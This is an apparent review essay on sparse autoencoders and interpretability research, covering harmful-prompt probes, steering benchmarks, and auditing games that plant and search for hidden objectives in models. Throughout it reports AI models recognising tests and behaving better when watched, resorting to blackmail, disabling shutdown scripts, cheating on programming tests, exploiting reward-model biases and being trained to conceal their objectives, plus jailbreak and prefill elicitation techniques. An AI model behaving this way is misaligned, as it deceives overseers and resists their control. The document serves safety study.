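Some of these faults come from particular SAE designs. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 use an activation function called JumpReLU, which sets small values to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training can then penalise the number of active features rather than their size, which removes the cause of shrinkage. Google DeepMind also uses Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest, then a larger part, and so on. In the example above, the small part might include London but not Hackney, so the London feature would have to fire for Hackney too. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page says that the method detects more useful concepts and resolves flaws, but this is the developer's description of its own product. Even a dictionary without absorption could differ from one training run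 to the next.

Another reply is that features exist but are not all single directions. Engels and others found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which fits their repeating order. An SAE's dictionary contains only directions, so it has to represent a curve with a series of entries, and a larger dictionary uses more of them. Two training runs might divide the same circle at different points. On this view, splitting and instability are expected when directions are used to describe a curve, and the remedy is to catalogue shapes. Templeton and colleagues thought multidimensional features were quite plausible.

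It would also make the list shorter. Olah had hoped for something like this in 2023, when he wrote that features seem to form families organised by some variable, as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 are by orientation. A catalogue of millions of entries could then be manageable, as a well-organised database is. Researchers don't know how much of a language model is organised this way, and a circle of weekdays is much simpler than a family that covers, for example, all the ways of misleading someone.

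The last reply is that a dictionary doesn't have to be unique to be useful. A road map and a geological map of the same country share few entries, and neither is wrong. If a dictionary helps people notice something they would have missed, or predict what the model does, it doesn't matter that another training run would have given a different one. This seems right for the efficiency claim, since what Bricken's team learned about base64 holds regardless of how many features describe it.

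Using several dictionaries works less well for showing that something is absent from the network. Suppose each dictionary has a 60% chance of containing a feature for the thing someone is worried about. If the misses were independent, the chance that at least one of three dictionaries contained it would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, and differences between training runs would be useful. But the misses are unlikely to be independent. A concept that is too rare for one dictionary is probably too rare for the others, and if the network holds the concept tacitly, none of them will have it.

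### What automated labelling saves

The largest Claude dictionary has 12 million working features, too many to describe by hand, so a model has to write the labels. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost $1,300. At that price, labelling the Claude features would cost around $10,000, and labelling a billion features would cost less than $1 million. The real price depends on which model writes the labels, but labelling is no longer the obstacle to a large catalogue, and training the dictionary costs far more.

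The most convincing way to check the labels would be to use the stricter score that Bills and colleagues devised for neurons, which is computed by running the model on activations predicted from the labels. Bricken and colleagues calculated in 2023 that doing this in the obvious way for 100,000 features would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens. At the same rate, 12 million features would cost between $1.5 million and $3 million per passage. Prices have fallen a lot since then and there may be shortcuts, but a proper test needs many passages.

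Templeton and colleagues used a check that took less work. They chose a few features for being easy to interpret, and had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well each feature's description fitted the text that activated it. One was the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to that name because most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The label is accurate only for strong activations. Cammarata had found much the same with a curve detector.

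Olah had a different reservation about leaving the work to AI. If people use one model to certify that another is safe, they need a reason to trust the first. He thought there were probably ways around this, but that many of them would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods. He preferred interpretability that people could do themselves, though he conceded that this might not be enough.

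## Detecting and steering a concept known in advance

A dictionary with gaps and some wrong labels would still be useful if it helped people do something better than they could without it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the team's own Gemma Scope dictionaries did this. They chose the task of detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful, including in kinds of prompt that were absent from the detector's training data. They chose it because it mattered to people outside interpretability and they thought SAEs might have an advantage on it.

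The researchers knew from the start which concept they wanted and had thousands of labelled examples. The experiment therefore tests whether a map makes it easier to find a concept people can already name, which is a narrow form of the efficiency claim.

### Two probes for harmful intent

The team compared two detectors, both working on activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The first was an ordinary linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the several thousand numbers in the activations x:

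score = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n + b

The second was a sparse probe, which does the same with the activities f of a few SAE features:

score = v_1 f_1 + v_2 f_2 + … + v_k f_k + c

The team varied k from 1 to 50. In one method, they chose the features whose average activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts.

The linear probe can use any pattern in its training data, including accidental ones. In an early version of the data, the harmful prompts were all instructions, and only the harmless ones contained questions. A probe could score well by treating question marks as a sign that a prompt was harmless, but it would then fail on a harmful question. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that the SAE would have a feature or a small group of features for each. If so, a probe limited to a few features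 should pick those and ignore accidental patterns, so it should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The team made the test prompts unfamiliar by taking them from different sources and changing the text around them. Some prompts had an added jailbreak, text meant to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Others looked harmful but came with an instruction that made them harmless.

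| | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | three role-playing prompts and a string of adversarial text | two other published jailbreaks |
| Innocuous instructions | count the words in this text; ignore this item in a list | repeat this in capitals; list synonyms for the key words |
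| Number | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and held-out prompts of the same kinds, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

The best single feature could not fit the training prompts. With about 20 features, the sparse probe fitted them and did nearly perfectly on held-out prompts of the same kinds, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The original SAEs had not been trained on real conversations, so the team trained them further on some. This closed only about half of the gap.

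Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, to see whether the SAE had lost the information altogether. The score fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. With the larger drop, a probe that had ranked about one pair in a thousand wrongly would now rank about one in twenty wrongly. The reconstruction error evidently contained information relevant to the task, which tests on familiar prompts alone would not have revealed.

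### What the failure says about SAEs

The team had several explanations and suspected that more than one was true. Harmful intent might not be a combination of a few concepts. The SAE might have missed the right concepts or learned imprecise versions of them. It might also have features for the accidental regularities, and a sparse probe could pick those as easily as the real ones. They also became unsure whether even an ideal SAE should perform better.

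Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether an SAE breaks activations down completely into clear concepts. He argued that even a perfect SAE might therefore not give sparse probes an advantage. He thought a fairer test would have people read the feature labels and decide which features the probe may use.

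A member of the team replied that the probing result was only one of several reasons for losing confidence in SAEs, along with other failed applications and problems such as absorption and missing features. If SAEs are worth the investment on practical grounds, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful prompts. Marks seems right that the result is weak evidence about completeness. But someone who needs a detector for harmful prompts should still train a linear probe, whatever the reason for the gap.

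The team acknowledged that the comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. They had noticed the question marks by looking at which SAE features best separated the two sets of prompts, and they then cleaned the data, which helped the linear probe too. They thought they might have found the problem without SAEs given more time, but weren't sure.

### The same comparison on 113 datasets

One task could be unrepresentative. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, worked on both.

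With so many possible SAE probes, some would beat the alternatives by luck. So the researchers asked whether having SAE probes as an option helps someone who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test score. With plenty of balanced data, this person would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and do very slightly worse on average than someone without SAE probes.

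The researchers had expected this but thought SAEs might help when the data was poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples and made one answer much rarer than the other. In a direct comparison with a linear probe, they also assigned random wrong labels to as many as half of the examples. On average, SAEs did not meaningfully improve results in any of these conditions. On eight tasks, the researchers also changed the test prompts, for instance by translating them, and the SAE probes often performed worse than linear probes.

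One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Some features in Claude work across languages, but a user can't tell from a short label whether a particular feature does. Another feature picked out Italian places almost perfectly (0.989) but was wrongly labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

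In 2024, Bricken and others at Anthropic reported that SAE probes had a small advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. They used each feature's highest value in the prompt, and for comparison did the same with each raw number in the activations. This comparison is weak because single numbers in the activations usually have no meaning by themselves. Kantamneni and colleagues found that using each feature's highest value raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes did better from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they compared against a probe on the raw activations that learns which tokens to use.

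Something similar happened with data cleaning. An SAE feature for ungrammatical text led the researchers to suspect that many labels in a well-known grammar dataset were wrong, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of them. An ordinary linear probe also flagged mislabelled sentences, although the single SAE feature classified them correctly more often. In another dataset, the researchers used SAE features to discover that AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human-written ones in a space. They could also have found this by running a linear probe over ordinary text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

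### Steering towards five hundred concepts

People also hope to use features for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for both detection and steering, using two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts per layer.

The simplest of the competing methods takes the average activations on text that contains the concept and subtracts the average on text that doesn't:

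w = average(with the concept) − average(without it)

The same vector w works for both steering and detection. The researchers used 144 examples per concept, and a language model wrote the text containing the concept. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the data for one concept cost under a cent.

To score steering, another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

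score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. If any rating is zero, the whole response scores zero, so a method can't score well by steering so hard that the model talks only about the concept.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, and finetuning (further training) came second. The difference of averages was among the best methods for detection. SAEs were not competitive at either task, even though the researchers took their concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept supposedly had its own feature.

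Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that poor labels, written by a language model, had made the features look less effective than they were. They relabelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags by how well a feature's activity predicted the tag, dropped features that seemed to have little influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each. With these features, SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains only a small number of parameters, but still fell short of prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an unfair advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

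Their result shows that some features in the dictionary steer well, and that bad labels make them hard to find. It gives less support to the efficiency claim, because the method needs labelled examples, and anyone who has those can take a difference of averages without training an SAE. The method also keeps only the best matches, but someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept can't swap it for another that has a good feature. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues had suggested the same.

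### When there are no clean examples

SAEs have outperformed other methods in some cases. Karvonen and others used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code, and the SAEs did better than the alternatives when labelled data was scarce. Smith and colleagues considered successes like this rather niche, since a regular expression is the kind of simple concept an SAE can easily capture. Nguyen and others found that SAE features were better at detecting personal information, though not on English-only data.

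Marks argues more generally that people sometimes know exactly which concept they are worried about but have no data that separates it from everything else. He and others studied a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and had learned to use gender as a shortcut. They restricted themselves to examples in which gender and profession were perfectly correlated, so they couldn't train a probe for gender alone. But people could read descriptions of the features the classifier relied on and switch off those related to gender.

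This is an advantage of identifying the parts before asking the question, and neither a linear probe nor a difference of averages offers it. The evidence for it has since weakened, because deleting gendered words from the text turned out to work well on the same task. Marks says this makes him less confident that the method will work on harder problems, though he still thinks the argument is sound. Someone in the same discussion doubted that the situation would come up much in practice, since people could work on making better data instead. That is probably true for gender, but it is less obvious for a concept like whether a model believes it is being tested, because any example a researcher writes is itself a test.

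### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Anthropic faced that problem in 2025 when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it thought it was being tested, so Anthropic could no longer use the score to predict how the model would behave elsewhere.

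Rewriting the tests to be more realistic would have been the obvious solution, but it is hard. Sonnet 4.5 could tell when a language model had written the text, which ruled out most cheap ways of producing new tests. A small group led by Jack Lindsey changed the model's activations instead. The group took a pair of contrasting prompts, used the difference between the activations as a direction v for awareness of being tested, and subtracted a multiple of it while the model took the tests:

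h′ = h − αv

Subtracting the direction left the model behaving badly in roughly 8% of cases, which Google DeepMind describes as a partial fix. It reports that the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, which SAEs did not beat. Its researchers, who had worked on SAEs the year before, would have predicted that SAEs would make an abstract concept like this easier to steer.

The 8% figure has a weakness, which Google DeepMind raises in a footnote. Two prompts never differ in exactly one respect, so v is probably a mixture of awareness of being tested (e) and other things (r):

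h − αv = h − αe − αr

Suppose r includes some of what makes the model careful or honest, perhaps because text about tests tends to go with good behaviour. Subtracting v would then make the model behave worse even if it would have behaved well in real use, and the 8% would measure damage done by the subtraction. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened here, but considers it important to check.

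Several other vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, but did not make it resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours in question. Those vectors may have only stopped the model from saying what it still represented internally. Or they may have removed the awareness, and the vectors that did produce blackmail did so through r. Subtracting a direction for an unrelated concept at the same strength would be a useful control, since this should not change behaviour if the effect comes from e. Another option is to study a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua and others have studied evaluation awareness in an open model that they trained to have it.

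A catalogue might help here by showing what else v contains. Someone could break v down into SAE features and look for any related to honesty or harm. But the result would depend on how well the dictionary reproduces v, and the probing experiment showed that the part a dictionary misses can be the part that matters.

### The argument for starting with a task

Google DeepMind published its essay in December 2025 to explain why its interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The essay's main example is the audit of Sonnet 4.5, where Lindsey's group understood the model's internals very incompletely, but well enough to repair a broken evaluation. The DeepMind team thinks most of the field's successes look like this. In its view, networks have some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that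 also matter for performance. Researchers, it says, have made progress in understanding the structure but very little in understanding the rules of thumb.

The essay also describes what went wrong with the team's own work on SAEs. For much of 2024, the team measured progress by how accurately a dictionary reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but zero error was unrealistic, and nobody could say what a smaller error would allow people to do. The team felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs would make models interpretable, but it learned much more once it tried to use them for something.

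This argument works well against using reconstruction error as a general measure of progress, but less well against using it to show that something is absent from a network. However, no one has specified how small the error must be to show absence.

The team now chooses its proxy tasks by working back from a goal. If the goal is to evaluate future models, an intermediate step is to stop models from acting differently when tested, and a proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in Sonnet 4.5. The team then tries the simplest methods first and turns to complicated ones only if those fail.

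Sometimes the simplest method is to read the model's written reasoning and test a change to the prompt, without looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning, and the model seemed confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied, and they investigated no further. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

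The team's advice depends partly on wanting results within about ten years, and it gives particular weight to the possibility that very capable AI arrives in two to five. Someone confident of having much longer would have less reason to hurry, though the team thinks frequent feedback would help them too. The team thinks reverse-engineering networks should remain one approach among several, but that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good by working on a concrete task.

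### What a target might miss

David Bau, whose group developed ROME, answered with a story about Venetian glass in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He compared pragmatic research to making spectacles, which were very useful. Galileo then used Venetian glass to build a better telescope, showed the senators ships fifty miles away and had his salary doubled. Later he pointed the telescope at the sky and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to find out what thinking is, and that people should take it even without a practical reason.

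A reader objected that Galileo was not looking idly, since he hoped to settle a decades-old argument among astronomers about the Earth and the Sun. Bau agreed and edited the post. The correction brings the two sides closer, because pointing a telescope at Jupiter to test Copernicus's theory is fairly similar to running an experiment with a proxy task. The two sides still disagree about whether the question has to have a use.

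In a comment on Google DeepMind's essay, Richard Ngo argued that asking researchers to explain in advance how their work will be useful may steer them away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, he said, could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and certainly not before they had the theories. Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from gradual improvements. Leo Gao's essay defending full understanding appeared within days of DeepMind's.

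The team's own example partly supports the critics. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told the team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. A higher rate of blackmail would also have been a terrible target, since the group wanted that rate to remain an unbiased measurement.

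Google DeepMind concedes that the objection about breakthroughs might be true, that its members disagree about how much undirected work there should be, and that some of the field should do it. But it thinks too many researchers already do this work because they enjoy it. It recommends following curiosity for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that would show whether the findings are real. After that, people can carry on if they make a deliberate decision to. It excuses Lindsey's group from some of this advice because the group has good judgement and early access to new models, where there is usually something to find.

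*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different complaint, that the pragmatic programme forces slow, expensive work on a model's internals to compete with methods that ignore the internals and only try to improve a metric. The research that survives will be whatever improved the metric, whether or not anyone understood the model better. On this view, it would be more honest to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

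Researchers can test their understanding of a model by using it to do a task. A student project that the team supervised compared a model trained to reason at length with the model it was made from. Their predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks. The students guessed that the original model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. They had the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The guess could easily have failed this test, and the team didn't think it mattered much whether another way of comparing the models would have led to the same guess.

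The complaint is still partly justified, because the team also says that most contributions to safety will be methods rather than findings, and it insists that methods be compared with simple alternatives. A good deal of research would therefore face the comparison the critics describe. That seems fair for anyone who claims to have a better detector, but it would be a bad way to judge a claim about how a model works.

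Even a good proxy task can stop tracking the goal once people optimise for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change of direction but identifies this as the main risk. The essay itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", which would do well on a benchmark but miss a model that lies strategically. The team proposes to keep looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, and to change the task when they do.

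Another commenter worried that simple methods work today because models don't detect them. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the first words of its answer, such as "My secret plan is". A more capable model might detect this technique. If so, a ranking of methods on current models might not hold for future ones, and methods that look inside the model might be more useful than they now appear. The commenter suggested testing this by teaching models about the technique.

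### What the team still uses SAEs for

After its probing experiments, the DeepMind team stopped prioritizing SAE research but didn't abandon SAEs. It calls them a powerful tool for discovery without labels, and recommends them for exploring puzzling behaviour and finding flaws in datasets. When researchers have a clear idea of what they want to study, the team thinks they do better to build a dataset for it.

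One of its examples comes from a project on why models make up facts. Without looking for them, the researchers found SAE features that respond to a name when the model can recall facts about the person or thing, and others that respond when it can't. By steering with these features, they could make a model invent facts where it would normally have answered "I don't know", or answer "I don't know" to simple questions. Other researchers have used SAEs to help uncover a goal that someone had hidden in a model.

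## Finding a hidden objective that nobody has named

An investigator who suspects that a model has learned an unintended goal, but doesn't know which one, can't collect the examples needed to train a linear probe. A catalogue of features made in advance should be most useful here, because the investigator can look through the active features for any that seem out of place.

In 2025 Marks and others at Anthropic tested this with an auditing game, in which some researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and four teams who hadn't been told the objective tried to find it. Google DeepMind cites the game as a good proxy task because it tests whether people understand what is happening inside a model. Researchers on both sides of the dispute over mapping therefore have reason to care about the result.

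### Training a model to hide its objective

The hidden objective was to earn high scores from reward models by exploiting their systematic biases, whether or not this helped the user. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers train language models to produce answers that it scores highly.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the three stages of training and reproduce them, with some changes, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download.

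The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as preferring answers that recommend films, encourage people to vote, or give numbers with needless decimal places.

In the second stage, they trained the model to exploit all but five of these biases. They sampled several answers to each prompt, scored each answer by how many biases it exploited, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. The model also began to exploit the other five biases more often, though it had only read about them, so it must have learned something more general than a separate habit for each bias.

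In the last stage, the researchers trained the model to conceal its objective. Claude, acting as an interrogator, tried to make it confess, and the researchers trained it to prefer answers that gave nothing away. According to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit flaws in this kind of training, so hiding the objective also helps the model pursue it. Before this stage, when Claude asked why an explanation of photosynthesis gave an efficiency as both "3.5%" and "1:28", the model blamed biases in reward models. Afterwards, it just said that it found the format helpful.

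### From a feature to the objective

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original game found the objective. The Llama copy shows how a feature dictionary can lead someone to the objective.

Sheshadri's group ran the copy on the prompts from the second stage and added up each feature's activity on the token that introduces the assistant's answer. They then looked at where else the 20 most active features fired. One of them, feature 30277, fired when the model exploited a bias by putting a country's population in brackets, adding unnecessary decimals, recommending a film or encouraging someone to vote.

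These habits have nothing obvious in common, so a feature that fires for all of them suggests a shared cause. The feature also fired on the synthetic documents where they described the biases and where they mentioned the invented Oxford study credited with discovering them. This connects the odd behaviour to what the model had read about reward models. Researchers would not have found this connection with a probe, because nobody would put populations, decimals and voting into one set of positive examples without already knowing what they share.

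However, the researchers already knew the hidden objective when they looked. In ordinary conversations with the original Llama model, feature 30277 fires mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and also on text about machine learning. A label based on those conversations might not have drawn anyone's attention. Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the objective.

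### The documents that gave it away

Marks and others trained the dictionary in the original game on the synthetic documents too. This made a feature for the objective more likely, since dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts. An objective that arose by accident would probably not come with documents explaining it. The Llama copy partly addresses this objection because its dictionary was not trained on the documents, but the most useful feature in that dictionary usually meant something else.

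Auditors could also use the documents to find the objective without looking inside the model. Semantic search finds passages by meaning, even if they share no words with the query. An auditor who noticed the film recommendations could search the training data for text about them and find a document that explained the bias. Marks later wrote that this was a good baseline. He took this as evidence that interpretability beats other methods on fewer tasks than people had thought, because training data turned out to be easier to understand by other means.

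Semantic search still isn't a general substitute, because a model could acquire a bad habit from its rewards without ever reading a description of it, and outside auditors may not have the training data. This game may have been easier than a real case, whether auditors used the dictionary or semantic search.

The original model also revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples when researchers had it write the user's next message instead of an answer, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a text about an assistant that was behaving strangely. At the higher rate, 20 independent samples would have a 91% chance of including at least one revealing passage, although someone would still have to recognise it.

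Neither trick worked on the Llama copy after its concealment training, but feature 30277 still fired when the copy exploited a bias. The training had stopped the model from talking about its objective without removing the activity associated with that objective. This is a good argument for examining a model's internals, although it comes from only one model and later comparisons have been less favourable.

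### Letting agents play the game

A game with four teams can't show how much any one tool contributes, because teams differ in skill and nobody can play again after learning the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving the same game to AI agents, which can play it repeatedly without remembering the answer.

Their investigator agent could talk to the model, analyse training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked for advice on a trip to Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water.

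The researchers found that both the interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. This result is the most direct support for using a network's internals to discover something unsuspected, and it comes from many attempts rather than four. But the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, and they acknowledge that this may make the results unrepresentative. All the wins also concern a single objective, taught through documents that the agent could search.

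### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* tests whether these results hold more widely. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, for example, and others favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing it and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. They report that, without this second step, the models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests and those trained on conversations in about 9%. The stronger method reduced these figures to about 2% and 1%.

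An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tools were black-box, meaning that they used only the model's inputs and outputs. One used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside any conversation, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. A similar tool that made the audited model write the user's messages reached 53.2%, and one that supplied the first words of its answers reached 51.6%. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than conversation. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available,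 the agent never tried it.

The dictionary tool ran the model on 50 general prompts, took the 50 most active SAE features at each token and discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it provided little benefit on any type of model. Internal tools that don't need a dictionary gave mixed results. Steering a model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, because the model often produced false confessions and the agent investigated those instead. The best internal tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a different kind of steering.

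The case that the researchers chose to show an SAE at its best was a model that subtly argues against regulating AI:

| Tool added to conversation | What it uses | Successes in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | inputs and outputs | 1 |
| SAE features | internals, with a dictionary | 8 |
| Activation oracle | internals, without a dictionary | 14 |
| First words of answers, varied by a helper model | inputs and outputs | 15 |
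| Plain text to continue, varied by a helper model | inputs and outputs | 15 |

The SAE showed features for AI governance and regulation, and the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared in the model's answers. So a catalogue can help an investigator find something that conversation alone usually misses, but here the alternatives did so more reliably. The researchers had also developed their tools on this model and 11 others, so all the scores in the table may be too high.

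Internal tools helped most on the easiest models, those trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. Five such tools, including the SAE, averaged 46.9% success on these models, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. On models with the stronger concealment training, the same tools did slightly worse than conversation, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped they would help most when a model conceals its objective well. Black-box tools had trouble too. On the hardest models, those trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, no tool beat conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

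Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the agent didn't know how to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. The researchers expect more capable agents to make better use of such evidence, which could improve results with every kind of tool.

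### Secrets of a known kind

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave the investigator a smaller problem in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained one group of models to give hints about a secret word without saying it, another to obey coded instructions without revealing them, and a third to answer as if it knew the user's gender while denying that it did. A separate model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret. The auditor knew what kind of secret to expect, so the task falls between detecting a known concept and discovering an unknown one.

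To choose which SAE features to show the auditor, the researchers scored each one:

score = average activation on the chosen tokens × log(1 / how often the feature fires in general)

A feature that fires on half of all tokens gives an auditor little information, so it is scored lower than a rarer feature with the same average activation. Using natural logarithms, its score is 0.69 times the average activation, while a feature that fires on 1% of tokens scores 4.6 times the average. For comparison, the researchers used the logit lens, which needs no dictionary. It converts activations from a middle layer into predicted tokens, as if that layer were the last.

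Both methods generally helped the auditor more than seeing only the prompt and the response. The same information from models without the secret mostly didn't help, so the signal came from the secret itself. Token lists worked better than descriptions of SAE features, which were broader and varied in quality. But the most effective techniques again used only inputs and outputs. When the researchers asked directly for the secret and supplied the first words of the reply, the auditor succeeded over 90% of the time with the coded instructions and the user's gender. With the secret word, almost no technique worked on direct questions.

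Tests with planted secrets can easily make internal methods look better than they are. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers trained the models for the secret word and the user's gender on little besides the secret, which left unusually strong traces in the models' activations. Internal methods then worked unrealistically well on the secret word. The researchers corrected this by mixing ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data.

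*AuditBench* has a similar weakness. It cites Minder and others, who found that narrow training leaves readable traces, and that an agent comparing a model's activations before and after training could infer the subject of the training much better than one that only prompted the model. That comparison needs no dictionary, but it does need a copy of the model from before the training. An objective that emerged gradually over long training might be harder to find this way.

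CHIVE, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. Its agents explain a behaviour by editing the prompt and measuring what changes over 30 responses. The researchers then asked other agents to predict the results. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted them no better than agents that had only read the conversation. This experiment tests explanation more than discovery, since somebody had already noticed the behaviour, but it gives no sign that internal tools do better when the behaviour wasn't planted.

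### When a search finds nothing

In all these successes, auditors found something that was there. An auditor who searches a dictionary and finds nothing suspicious can conclude much less, because the search can miss a hidden objective in several ways.

The dictionary may have no feature for a hidden objective even if the model has one. Feature 30277 is a milder example of the same problem. An auditor who searched the labels for something about pleasing reward models might have found nothing, even though the Llama copy had that objective.

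A feature may also exist but not be active during the test. One *AuditBench* model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped to find this, perhaps because the general prompts didn't suggest that the user was such a researcher. The agent usually succeeded when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, since the model then produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. Similarly, Cywiński's group thinks its internal methods did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without representing it internally. Even with a complete dictionary, auditors would still need to know which inputs to test.

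How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on how often the method finds what it is looking for. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, and the method never raises a false alarm. If it finds half of such objectives, as the SAE did in the regulation case, the chance that one remains after a failed search is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%

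The figure is 0.7% for a method that succeeds 15 times out of 16, and 8.0% for one that succeeds 22.2% of the time, which is the average across tools on *AuditBench*'s hardest models. These calculations assume that real objectives are as easy to find as planted ones, and nobody knows whether they are.

The assumption about false alarms is also generous. Every *AuditBench* model has a hidden behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did include models without one in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They mixed three versions of Claude that they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic with two that they hadn't. A human auditor, working from about 2,100 test conversations produced by an automated agent, classified all five correctly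 within two hours. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three and below 50% for the other two. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence for the other two got lost among thousands of conversations.

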